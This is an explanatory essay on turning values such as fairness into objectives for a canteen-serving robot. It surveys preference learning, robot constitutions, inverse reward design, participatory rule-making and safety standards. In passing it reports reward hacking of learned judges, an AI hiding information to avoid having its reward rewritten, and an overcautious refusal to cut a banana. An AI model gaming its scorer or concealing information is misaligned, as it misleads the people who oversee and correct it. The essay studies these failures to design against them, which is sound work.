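If people judge a canteen robot's servings by comparing photographs taken from above, it could learn a similar trick and spread a small helping across a wide plate to make it look bigger. A second camera would expose this, but no photograph of the plate would show the judges that Chloe missed breakfast. The longer the robot optimizes the learned score, the more likely it is to find such weaknesses, as chatbots did when researchers trained them to score well with imitations of a judge.

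The comparison method also has no good way to represent disagreement. If 60 judges want lunch divided by need and 40 want equal shares, division by need scores 0.4 higher. A single undecided judge who chose need 60% of the time would produce the same difference. In either case, a robot that maximizes the score divides lunch by need every day. It would do the same if only one judge, rather than 40, had wanted equal shares.

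Disagreement can even disappear from the scores. Suppose there are three equal groups of judges. The first ranks need first, equal shares second and work third. The second ranks equal shares first, work second and need third. The third ranks work first, need second and equal shares third. Two-thirds of the judges then prefer need to equal shares, two-thirds prefer equal shares to work, and two-thirds prefer work to need. The scores that best fit these answers are all equal, as they would be if the judges had no preferences and chose at random.

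### Instructions in ordinary words

A sentence can tell a robot what photographs of trays leave out, such as that Chloe missed breakfast. LaCroix argues that machines can't share people's values in any robust way without language. He compares the problem to buying groceries online, where the customer wants fresh food but the grocer wants to get rid of old stock. Such problems arise largely because one side knows things that the other doesn't, and he argues that only language can carry enough information to solve the complex ones. His argument leaves open whether language is enough.

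Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, let designers give robots instructions in ordinary words. These instructions can be what lawyers call rules, such as "put 500 g on each tray", or standards, such as "take reasonable care that everyone has enough", which leave more to judgment. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) recommends standards for the gaps that any set of instructions leaves. Courts have applied words like "reasonable" to many cases, and a model can learn from those decisions.

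Even simple rules can be hard to turn into code. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to enforce speed limits. Given the same driving data, the programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets.

Nay also tested whether language models understood fiduciary duty, the obligation of someone such as a financial adviser to act in a client's interest. He used court opinions to label actions as consistent with the duty or not. OpenAI's newest model at the time answered 78% correctly, while a model from 2020 answered 27% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Current models are far more capable, so these figures mainly show how quickly the ability appeared.

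A legal standard gives the canteen robot more guidance than the word "fair" alone, but fiduciary duty fits a canteen poorly because an adviser can put one client first, while the robot serves four people with competing claims. Nay sees democratically made law as the most legitimate available record of a society's values, though he accepts that it partly reflects who has held power.

### Robot constitutions

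Roboticists who were asked in 2009 about building Asimov's laws into robots answered that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells this exchange and argues that language models have made it possible to program robots with such laws. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a designer places at the start of a model's instructions. The model can then check whether a proposed action breaks any of the rules.

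The Google DeepMind researchers had AI models write most of the rules. A model was given an ordinary photograph from a robot's camera and suggested a dangerous addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." To improve a rule, a model invented a case in which the rule gave the wrong result, then amended the rule.

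They also built ASIMOV, a set of test questions based on such scenes, on hospital injury reports and on dilemmas, some from science fiction. The model had to say whether an instruction was undesirable or broke its constitution, and the researchers compared its answers with human judgments. They repeated the test after telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024:

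| Constitution | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to reverse good and bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 128 generated rules after ten amendments | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average, 84.3%, is far above the model's 58.6% without a constitution, but most of this gain comes from the reversed test. With ordinary instructions, the best set of rules added only about 4 points, and even that comparison is rough because the model had to answer a vaguer question when it had no constitution. Most of the rules' content was evidently already in the model. Detailed rules helped most when the model's own judgment was unreliable, since reversing its values does not change the meaning of "do not leave the fenced area". The winning constitution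 was about 298,000 characters long, too long for most people to check.

Sermanet and colleagues still think the rules are worth writing down because people can read and change them. They say no constitution can be perfect and that a model needs common sense to apply one. In a live demonstration, their system objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because a rule prohibited harming living things. The researchers count the objection about the banana as a failure, but they consider the egg a moral question on which people disagree.

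### Knowing a rule and following it

A robot needs to act on a concept as well as answer questions about it. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) released a second version of the benchmark with new written scenarios, generated videos and pictures. Three leading models at the time correctly named the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of written scenarios. They did worse at judging how an action would change the risk, where the best score was 74%.

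The picture test was harder still. For example, a model might have to point to objects in a picture that its robot could safely lift, given a limit of 20 kg. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the responses broke the stated limit. The models also had to estimate weight and shape from the picture, so these failures don't prove that they understood the limits and ignored them. But either kind of error can cause the same accident. Models did better with more time to reason, and training them to reason about a robot's physical limits helped further.

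Google's newer tests more closely reflect how a robot would act. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model that directs a robot refuses unsafe commands, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its newest model of this kind stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. The model also outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people.

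It is easier to check whether a robot stops for a person than whether it shares lunch fairly, and training that teaches a model to behave well in one case may not carry over to the other. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic describe experiments on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct in a test with fictional dilemmas almost disappeared. Training on documents that explained how Claude should behave and why also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

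This suggests that a canteen robot should learn why Dev can't have the stew, not just that he can't. A robot that knows the reason might also check the stock in a new soup for celery. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The experiments show that teaching reasons can help, but it may not help everywhere.

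A robot may also fail to act on an instruction that its language model has interpreted correctly. For example, robots told to pick up a different object mostly picked up the usual one.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Inverse reinforcement learning and the comparison method are both meant to learn people's preferences. Tan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target, however accurately a robot learns them. A preference is only a person's ranking of one option above another. People construct their preferences from reasons, using richer concepts such as health, honesty or helpfulness. A robot that doesn't know those reasons can't tell how a preference should apply to a new case.

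Suppose two judges both choose the lunch that gives Dev the largest helping. One thinks he needs it, and the other is his friend. Their answers are identical, so the robot learns the same thing from both. On a day when Dev has already eaten, only the friend would still want him to have the most.

The reason may also be a bad one. A learned preference for serving friends first is still favoritism, and neither method tests whether a preference is acceptable. Preferences change too, so a robot would have to decide whether to serve Ben what he wants now or what he would want after thinking about it.

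Tan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate them. A canteen robot would follow the standards of a good canteen server, so it would feed Dev even if most diners wanted him to go hungry.

Defenders of preference learning can reply that a robot with a narrow job doesn't need all this. Tan and colleagues largely agree, accepting learned rewards for limited tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one value off against another. A canteen robot's job is similarly limited, but the diners may not be willing to trade need off against equal treatment. If they aren't, a single learned reward would hide their disagreement.

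Another objection is that the proposal still relies on preferences. People who negotiate a standard express preferences about standards, and those who disagree about need and work will probably disagree about what a good server does. This is true, but a preference about a general standard is easier to defend to other people than a preference for a particular tray. Dev's friend would have trouble persuading the other diners to accept "friends first" as a rule. The robot can then use preferences as evidence of what people value without maximizing those preferences.

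### Where learning narrows the gap

Learning helps most with measuring a concept once it has been defined. People who know the facts can judge whether a portion of food is too small for someone who missed breakfast, which a weighing scale can't measure. A trained model can often predict their judgment.

Learning a concept from people or language models helps less with turning that concept into a definition. Nobody has to write down what "fair" means, but somebody still chooses the judges, decides what they see and combines their answers. Those choices determine whose idea of fairness the robot learns. A language model has absorbed many ideas of fairness, so someone still has to tell it which one to use when they conflict. If that choice is written in a constitution short enough to read, the people the robot serves can see it and object to it.

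Learning a concept doesn't close the gap between measuring it and pursuing it, and may widen that gap. A designer who writes a formula for tray weight can see that it ignores calories, but nobody can read the errors in a learned score because they are spread through a neural network. Training on reasons may make a robot's behavior more consistent, but so far the evidence comes from language models answering in text, not from robots.

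## What designers can do about the gap

Designers who accept that some gap will remain can plan for it. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) call errors in reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" and compare reward functions to contracts. Economists know that nobody can write a contract that covers everything, so they study how to write good incomplete ones. A robot's designer can likewise ask which mistakes the reward function is likely to cause, who would notice them and who could correct them.

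### A task the formula can handle

The simplest response is to give the robot a smaller job. A robot that fills trays to a weight set by dietitians doesn't need a theory of justice, because people have already made the difficult decisions.

Food Drop, a program in Indiana, sends food banks truckloads of food that would otherwise go to landfill. An employee used to choose the food bank for each load, which took a lot of time, and a few food banks got most of the food. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes the software that took over this job in April 2024. The software finds the food bank nearest to the driver's starting point and the one nearest to the driver's destination, then assigns the load to whichever has received less food per person it serves.

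Fairness here means only that people served by different food banks should get food of equal total value. The researchers prove that their rule never sends a driver more than three times as far as the shortest route that passes a food bank, and that no rule with a lower limit can guarantee a worthwhile degree of fairness on every map. In simulations of Indiana, drivers traveled on average only 12% farther than the shortest such route, and the amounts per person soon became nearly equal.

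The model treats everyone's food preferences as the same. The old national system had the same weakness and offered potatoes to Idaho. But a food bank can refuse a load, and after five refusals a person takes over. A rough proxy does less damage when someone who knows more can turn down the result. Narrowing the task still leaves the rest of it to people. For example, the software doesn't help a food bank decide how to divide a truckload among its own clients.

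### From values to requirements

For a broader task, designers need a record of how each value became a number. In 2013 the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a "values hierarchy", with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In one of his examples, egg farming, the value of animal welfare leads to the norm that hens should have enough living space, which leads to a minimum floor area per hen. Each level makes the one above it more specific and provides the reason for the one below.

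At each step from a value to a norm to a requirement, the designer should ask whether meeting the more specific item counts as meeting the more general one. In a canteen, fairness might become the norm that everyone gets enough to eat, and then the requirement that every tray holds at least 450 kcal. The first step leaves out whether someone earned a larger share by working in the kitchen, and the second leaves out whether the diner can digest the food. If the designer records these omissions, an engineer who later finds the number 450 in the code can learn what it was for and recognize when it no longer fits.

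IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, turns this idea into a process. A team describes how people will use a system, asks those affected which values are at stake, ranks the values and derives requirements from them. The process takes time, and the evidence for it so far consists mainly of case studies. The team also makes the final choice of values, so a company could follow every step and still build a robot that divides lunch by weight. But the company would have to write down why it thought weight was fair, and others could challenge that reason.

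### Keeping objectives apart

A written list of requirements often shows that they conflict. A weighted sum settles such conflicts through its weights, where few people will see them. The designer can instead turn some requirements into constraints. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the problem as finding the most useful policy among those that satisfy the norms:

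$$\max_{\pi} \; U(\pi) \quad \text{such that } \pi \text{ satisfies every norm}$$

No amount of extra speed can then justify putting celery on Dev's tray. The designer should check such a constraint case by case, because an average can hide rare violations. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) compares four ways of training ethical behavior on dilemmas in a simulated world. It concludes that when violations can't be undone, "an agent that is ethical on average is not ethical". If a robot gives Dev celery in one lunch out of 500, it obeys the rule 99.8% of the time, but over a year of 250 lunches he has a 39% chance of getting celery at least once.

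Some wishes have no obvious limit, so they are hard to write as constraints. A canteen manager may want both speed and cleanliness and be willing to give up a little of one for the other. In 2021 Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, tested formulas for such cases. One of them transforms the robot's score $x$ on each objective before adding up the results:

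$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x + 1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A score of zero means an action is no better or worse than doing nothing. Suppose a shortcut gains 5 points for speed and loses 2 for hygiene. A plain sum scores the shortcut at 3, so the robot takes it. The formula turns the gain into 1.8 and the loss into −6.4, so the robot rejects the shortcut. It would still accept a loss of 0.1 in hygiene for the same gain in speed, whereas a robot following strict maximin would do nothing rather than accept any loss.

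Smith and his co-authors compared five methods in four small simulated worlds. All five eventually learned the tasks about equally well, and none was clearly best during learning. In one world, an agent had to deliver bottles without dropping any. When they multiplied the reward for deliveries by 100, one new formula scored 5.4, while an established method based on thresholds scored 2.0 and another new formula scored −16.3. But when they multiplied the safety penalty by 100 instead, the first formula's score fell to −4.3. The designer therefore still has to decide how large a unit of one goal, such as hygiene, is compared with a unit of another, such as speed.

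Separate objectives can also keep a robot from acting. If each action has a one in five chance of making each of 20 objectives worse, only about 1% of actions make none of them worse. A robot that gives heavy weight to losses may then do nothing.

### Ranking the rules

A designer who can't give exact weights to rules may still know which matter most. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) describes a way for learning robots to use such a ranking. A restraining bolt is named after a device in Star Wars that makes droids obey. In this version, the designer ranks the rules and describes in formal logic what would break each one. An algorithm then calculates the smallest penalties that will make the robot respect the ranking. Penalties for breaking rules work better here than rewards for following them, because a robot could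 prolong its work to collect more rewards.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated merchant that gathers wood and ore to sell at a market. When the only rule was to avoid dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out, because it couldn't reach the market without crossing one. The researchers then added a higher-ranked rule to reach the market before sunset. The merchant crossed one dangerous area and avoided a second, although it could have gathered more goods by crossing both.

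Rules can also cover what to do after breaking another rule. In one test, a merchant had to give up its goods if bandits attacked it in a dangerous area. A canteen robot could have one rule against spilling soup and another requiring it to stop and warn people if it spills any.

Neufeld and her co-authors prove that a robot with the best policy under these penalties breaks the highest-ranked rule as rarely as possible, then the next one as rarely as the first allows, and so on. This guarantee covers only violations that the robot can detect, so it would help more with preventing spilled soup than with preventing humiliation. The calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory for one small map. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) combines restraining bolts with neural networks to make the method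 practical for larger problems.

### Reading the formula as evidence

Constraints and ranked rules cover only the situations that somebody thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to deal with the rest. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and takes into account the settings the designer had in mind when writing it. People interpret speech in a similar way. When someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all are, because otherwise the speaker would have said so.

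The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the setting they had in mind:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta \, V(\tilde{w}, w^*)\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the written objective and $w^*$ is the true one. $V$ measures how well the robot would do on the true objective if it followed the written one in the test setting. A higher β means the designer is better at writing objectives. The robot uses the written objective to infer what the designer probably meant.

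Suppose the designer tested the canteen robot in a kitchen that served only stew. The designer might want equal weight, equal calories or the most food for Ana, and could have written any of these as the formula. The designer wrote equal weight. Equal weights of stew have equal calories, so this formula would have worked perfectly for a designer who wanted either, but badly for one who wanted to favor Ana. If perfect behavior is worth 1, bad behavior is worth 0 and β is 3, a robot that initially treated the three goals as equally likely should assign a probability of 48% to equal weight, 48% to equal calories and 4% to favoring Ana.

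Then broth appears on the menu. Giving two diners stew and two diners broth divides the food equally by weight but very unequally by calories. Giving everyone a half portion of each divides it equally by both measures, so a cautious robot does that, even though nobody has corrected its formula.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways for a robot to be cautious. The robot can choose the option with the best worst-case score across the likely objectives, either at each step or over a whole route. It can also compare each score with that of a familiar reference point.

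Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors tested their method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer rewarded the robot for reaching a target quickly and for taking dirt paths rather than grass. The training map contained no lava, but the test maps did. A robot that simply maximized the reward drove through the lava, while one that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted went around it. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed during training gave conflicting readings, so that some squares registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The first robot went to those squares, but the second went to a target that registered on both sensors. The second robot also avoided the lava in harder versions, where it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector.

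These results come from small simulations. The robot also needs information about where the designer tested the formula. As in inverse reinforcement learning, it can't infer an objective that is missing from its list of candidates. And caution makes a robot less useful, because it may avoid serving a harmless new pudding.

### When to ask

The robot could ask the cook about the pudding. Asking is worthwhile when the expected penalty for a mistake is higher than the penalty for interrupting someone. If a wrong tray loses 50 points and an interruption loses 1, the robot should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2%. But this calculation depends on how bad the mistake would be, which an incomplete objective may not include.

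Smith and colleagues suggest a rule that doesn't need this estimate. The robot scores its options with both its loss-averse formula and a plain sum of its objectives. It asks for help if an action scores better than doing nothing on the plain sum but not on the loss-averse formula, and it has no other usable plan. If doing nothing scores best on both, it doesn't ask. The researchers did not test this rule, but it would limit questions to cases where the objectives conflict.

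The person also needs time to think about the answer. At 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that redistributes surplus food, a dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. A dispatcher that busy could easily start approving whatever the software suggests.

### A rule made by the people it affects

412 Food Rescue wanted software to help its dispatchers match donated food with organizations, but someone first had to decide what made a match fair. *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017) reports interviews with 31 people, including donors, volunteers and food pantry clients. At the time, food often went to organizations that the coordinator happened to remember or that usually answered the phone.

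In a second project, which they published in 2019, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI*, had 23 participants build the matching rule. They came from the nonprofit's staff, the organizations that receive food, the volunteers who drive it and the donors. The process had these steps:

1. The researchers used interviews to choose eight factors, such as travel time, local poverty and the time since an organization's last donation.
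2. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, and a program learned a weighted sum from the answers.
3. Participants who wanted to could also write their own scoring rule.
4. Those who had both saw where the two disagreed and chose one to represent them.
5. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients and gives them points. With ten recipients, first place earns 9 points, second place 8, and last place none.
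6. The software shows the 12 recipients with the most points to a dispatcher, who makes the final choice.

Of the fifteen participants who completed every stage, ten chose the model the program had learned and five chose the rule they had written. One man preferred his own rule, which matched 76% of his answers, to a learned model that matched 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles rather than individual cases. A staff member's written rule favored poorer areas, but her comparisons favored short trips. She kept the learned model because it was more practical. The way the researchers asked therefore affected which values went into the rule.

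Nearly all the participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the staff, 24% to the recipient organizations, 19% to the volunteers and 11% to the donors. Since there were three staff members and eight people from recipient organizations, each staff member had about five times as much influence as each recipient.

The researchers then applied the rule to 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

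| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organizations, from 0 (none) to 100 | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The participants' rule did better on every measure. Choosing recipients at random would have reduced inequality further, to 32, but it would not have favored poorer areas. The comparison was a simulation, so it can't show whether each organization would have answered the phone.

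Participation was also slow and incomplete. People attended up to five sessions over a year. All but one were white, and the people who eat the food had no vote, although staff from the recipient organizations spoke for them. Seeing everyone's models increased some participants' trust, but one volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after learning how little weight its staff gave to poverty.

### How contracts get filled in

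Even a rule that everyone has helped to write will have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas, but the contract leaves out these exceptions. Courts and customs supply them.

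Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, writing down every case costs too much, and courts can't check some facts. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. People also leave some gaps in contracts on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a third party decide once they know more. A designer can do the same by setting a date to revise the reward function and naming someone to interpret it until then.

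A new canteen worker who is told to "give everyone 500 g" knows that this doesn't include food that would make someone ill. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to use law and culture to fill the gaps in their instructions in the same way. Language models have made this more realistic since 2018. The cook or a committee of diners could decide the cases that remain unclear, as a court would.

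The comparison has limits. Courts usually act after something has gone wrong, and they influence behavior partly because people want to avoid paying damages. A canteen robot has no money to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the company that makes or runs it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also warn that an advanced system might hide information if it predicted that people would otherwise rewrite its reward.

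### Routes of appeal

A diner whom the robot has treated wrongly needs a way to get the decision changed. Dev, for example, must be able to find out what the robot gave him and why, and to reach someone with the authority to correct it before lunch is over. That person should also be able to get the rule changed so that other diners don't have the same problem tomorrow.

The EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions and have a human review them. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A decision about what to serve for lunch probably doesn't qualify, so the canteen would be offering appeals by choice.

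Appeals reveal only the mistakes that people report. Staff at 412 Food Rescue had assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips, but the volunteers' models varied widely. One staff member realized that she had mostly been hearing from people with complaints. The canteen should therefore check some trays at random, including those of diners who never complain. An appeal also can't undo an allergic reaction, so the robot still needs a constraint on allergens.

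### Whose standard to build in

People may judge a robot's action differently when they think about who programmed it. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, April 2026) reported an experiment with 1,002 adults in the United States. Participants read about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. Switching the train to a side track would save the four but kill another miner. In different versions, participants judged a human repairman, a repair robot, a robot that the company's engineers had programmed, or the engineers themselves.

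| Who the participants judged | Switching is permissible | Switching is what they should do |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, with no mention of engineers | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

A majority approved of switching in every version, but support was lower when the story mentioned the engineers. The largest difference was over what they should do, with support 13 points lower for the engineers than for the robot in the story that didn't mention them. The differences from the repairman were smaller, and some could be due to chance.

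Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. Programming a robot turns a single tragic choice into a policy for all future cases, which people may find harder to accept. They may also object to leaving such a choice to a machine at all. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

A designer could build in the standard people apply to human workers, the one they apply to robots or the one they apply to engineers. Chen and Xie leave the choice open. The standard for engineers seems the most suitable, because an engineer has time to think and decides for many cases at once. People also usually know, or will find out, that somebody programmed the robot. But the survey shows only what some Americans think about a hypothetical train, and a stricter rule isn't always better.

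The answers also support keeping constraints separate from the score. Eighty-nine participants said that switching the train was impermissible but should be done anyway. A single number for each action can't represent both parts of that judgment.

### What safety rules require

Designers must also meet legal and technical requirements, which deal mainly with safety. ISO 13482, an international standard from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that fetch and carry things. A revision extends it to service robots in general. Manufacturers who follow it must identify hazards such as collisions, battery faults and wrong decisions by the robot. They must design out these hazards where they can, then add protective devices, then warn users about the remaining risks.

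The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It goes slightly beyond physical injury by requiring manufacturers to limit the psychological stress that working with a machine can cause. A machine that learns and acts with some autonomy must stay within its defined task and area. It must also give its operators an understandable explanation of what it is going to do and why, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe.

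Neither document contains a test for fairness or happiness. A robot that gives two diners 750 kcal and the other two 150 kcal could comply with both as long as it doesn't burn, hit or frighten anyone. Discrimination law might apply if the robot regularly gave less to people with a disability, but it wouldn't help diners who got broth because of where they stood in line.

### A design record for the canteen

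The designer of the canteen robot could put these decisions on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Divide the food that the cook has prepared among the diners |
| Value and norm | Fairness: everyone gets enough before anyone gets more |
| Requirement | At least 450 kcal that each diner can safely eat, then calories as equal as possible |
| What this leaves out | Appetite, taste, missed meals, work in the kitchen |
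| Constraint | No food containing anything on the diner's allergy list |
| Untested conditions | The robot serves a new dish only after the cook has checked the recipe |
| Handover | The robot calls the cook if it can't give everyone the minimum |
| Who made the rule | Diners and kitchen staff, who review it every six months |
| Appeal | The cook can change a tray at once, and a diners' committee can change the rule |
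| Checks | Staff inspect the kitchen and ten random trays every week |

Today the robot again has a kilogram of stew and a kilogram of broth to divide among Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. Dev is allergic to the celery in the stew, and all the broth together contains only 300 kcal, so the robot can't give him the minimum. It calls the cook, who finds 500 kcal of bread and cheese for him. The robot adds 250 g of broth to Dev's tray and gives each of the others 333 g of stew and 250 g of broth. Each of them now has 575 kcal.

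Chloe missed breakfast and is still hungry. Missed meals are on the list of things the requirement leaves out, so the cook doesn't treat her equal portion as proof that she has had enough, and cuts her more bread.
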